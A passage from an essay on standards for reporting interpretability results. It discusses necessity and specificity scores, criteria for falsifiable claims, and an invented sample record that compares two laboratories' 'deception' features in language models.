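- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people predict or correct what the model does.

They want researchers to report all five, including failures and comparisons with simple baselines. They also suggest formulas for each dimension. Two of those for causal validity are:

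necessity = 1 − (performance without the components / normal performance)

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on target and control behaviours

Suppose a model lies in 80% of cases when asked to, but in only 20% after researchers remove a "deception" feature. The necessity score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. If removing the feature also changes each of two control behaviours by 10 percentage points, specificity is 60/(60 + 2 × 10), or 0.75. With six such controls, it would be 60/(60 + 6 × 10), or 0.5. Two laboratories can therefore compare specificity scores only if they use the same controls.

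The necessity score also depends on how well a model could do by guessing. On a test with two possible answers, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% has lost all relevant ability, but the necessity score is only 0.375. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas may be better in some cases, that any pass mark may be arbitrary, and that measuring all five dimensions could be impractical for large studies.

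In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set three broader criteria, that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One of their examples is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. If all the doctors in the training data are men, and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either doctors or men. Only new inputs, such as a text about a female doctor, can show which description is right.

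Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three criteria. They rate SAEs as possibly falsifiable and possibly predictive, but not reproducible. In one of their examples, a refusal feature identified in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Their verdict on SAEs is too broad to be useful in a registry. Gerasimov and colleagues found that some latents recur in nearly every training run and others in almost none, so a registry should record reproducibility separately for each latent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) similarly rates ten interpretability studies separately and points to the evidence behind each rating.

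These proposals would make individual studies easier to check, but they don't include a rule for deciding when features in two different models are the same. The closest to such a rule is Barez and colleagues' stability score, which compares features found with different seeds.

### The case against early standards

Standards set now could commit the field to the wrong unit. A registry based on Network Dissection would have listed neurons, many of which are polysemantic in language models. A registry of SAE latents could also become outdated, since latents split, absorb each other and change when researchers retrain the SAE. If journals or regulators required results to be stated in terms of latents, a researcher who had found a circular structure would have no good way to report it.

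Networks may also use concepts that people have no names for. A required vocabulary would leave these out or give them the nearest available name, as happened with "crosswalk". This would be especially harmful in safety research, because a list written in advance won't include a dangerous mechanism that nobody has thought of.

Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can be minimal and open to revision. They expect general techniques, such as copying activations between runs, to remain in use even as particular methods change. They also argue against waiting, because the field will become harder to organise as it grows. These replies are good ones for experimental practice but less convincing for features, because listing features requires a definition of a feature and copying activations does not.

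One of their precedents, a biology standard called MIAME, suggests a way around this problem. Biologists introduced it in 2001 for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. It specifies the minimum information that researchers must report so that others can interpret and repeat the experiment. Researchers can follow such a standard without agreeing on what the results mean.

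In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) doubt that the spread of successful methods could produce agreement without any standards. They argue that deep learning could advance without a settled theory because researchers could see predictions improving, but research on explanations has no such clear measure of progress.

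They also had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three major conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The exact percentages are uncertain, because its answers matched the researchers' in only 22 of the 25 cases they checked, but the gap is probably too large for such errors to explain.

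For now, it is probably best to standardise what laboratories measure and report, but let them choose their own units and labels.

### A sample record

The record below combines these proposals with the evidence on matching features. It compares the "deception" features of two laboratories that study models of different sizes. No laboratory uses this record, and all the numbers are invented.

Both laboratories test their features on the same 400 passages. In 100 of these someone lies, and in another 100 someone withholds information. The other 200 are near-misses: 100 stories about con men in which nobody lies or hides anything, and 100 passages in which someone makes an honest mistake.

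| Field | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Model A, layer 40, 8,000 numbers | Model B, layer 12, 2,000 numbers | Identifies the feature |
| Direction | File of 8,000 numbers | File of 2,000 numbers | Lets others repeat the tests |
| Corpus | 10 million tokens from a public collection | The same tokens | Sets the threshold |
| Activation threshold | 10% of the highest value in the corpus; exceeded on 0.20% of tokens | 10% of the highest value in the corpus; exceeded on 0.09% of tokens | Defines when the feature fires |
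| Positive test set | Fires on 90 lies and 80 cases of withholding | Fires on 85 lies and 10 cases of withholding | Shows what the features have in common |
| Near-miss test set | Fires on 10 con-man stories and 5 mistakes | Fires on 5 con-man stories and 2 mistakes | Shows where each feature stops |
| Causal effect of turning the feature up | Lying rises from 4% to 31% of replies, withholding from 5% to 27% | Lying rises from 5% to 28% of replies, withholding from 6% to 7% | Can confirm or overturn a match |
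| Seed stability | Found in 9 of 10 new SAEs | Found in 8 of 10 new SAEs | Shows whether a verdict is possible |
| Matching method: share of this feature's passages on which the other also fires | 50% (chance level 26%) | 91% (chance level 46%) | Decides between the verdicts |
| Label | "Deception" | "Deception" | None |

Laboratory 1's feature fires on 185 passages, Laboratory 2's fires on 102, and both fire on 93. Laboratory 1's feature therefore covers 91% of Laboratory 2's passages, while Laboratory 2's covers only 50% of Laboratory 1's. By chance, each feature would cover the same share of the other's passages as it does of all 400. This chance level is high here because half the passages are about lying or withholding information. A test on random text would have a lower chance level but few near-misses.

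To interpret the two shares, the laboratories also need to know how high they are when each laboratory compares its feature with the version in a retrained SAE. Suppose this is about 95%. The verdict would then depend mainly on the matching and causal fields:

- The features are the same if both shares are close to 95% and turning up either feature has similar effects.
- One feature is narrower if the other covers nearly all of its passages but not the reverse, and it causes only some of the other's effects.
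- The features are different if both shares are close to chance, or if their effects are unrelated.

By these rules, Laboratory 2's feature is narrower. It fires mainly on lies, and turning it up makes the model lie more often but hardly affects how often it withholds information. Better labels would be "lying" for this feature and "lying or withholding information" for Laboratory 1's.

Some pairs won't fit any of these verdicts. If both shares are 60%, the features overlap but neither is narrower, so the laboratories should report only the numbers. If a feature appears in only one of ten retrained SAEs, they should not give a verdict.

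Two features that fire on the same passages but have different effects count as the same under a definition based on nameable properties, but as different under one based on causal roles. The laboratories therefore have to state which definition they are using, and the rules above assume a causal one.

If the laboratories chose thresholds that made both features fire on the same share of tokens, as Network Dissection did with its units, they could hide that one feature is narrower. The direction field also needs to allow more than one direction, because for a structure such as the weekday circle, a laboratory would have to give two directions that span the plane.

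The cut-offs, such as how close to 95% is close enough, are still a matter of judgement. Laboratories could set them by first applying the rules to networks with planted circuits, where they already know which features match.
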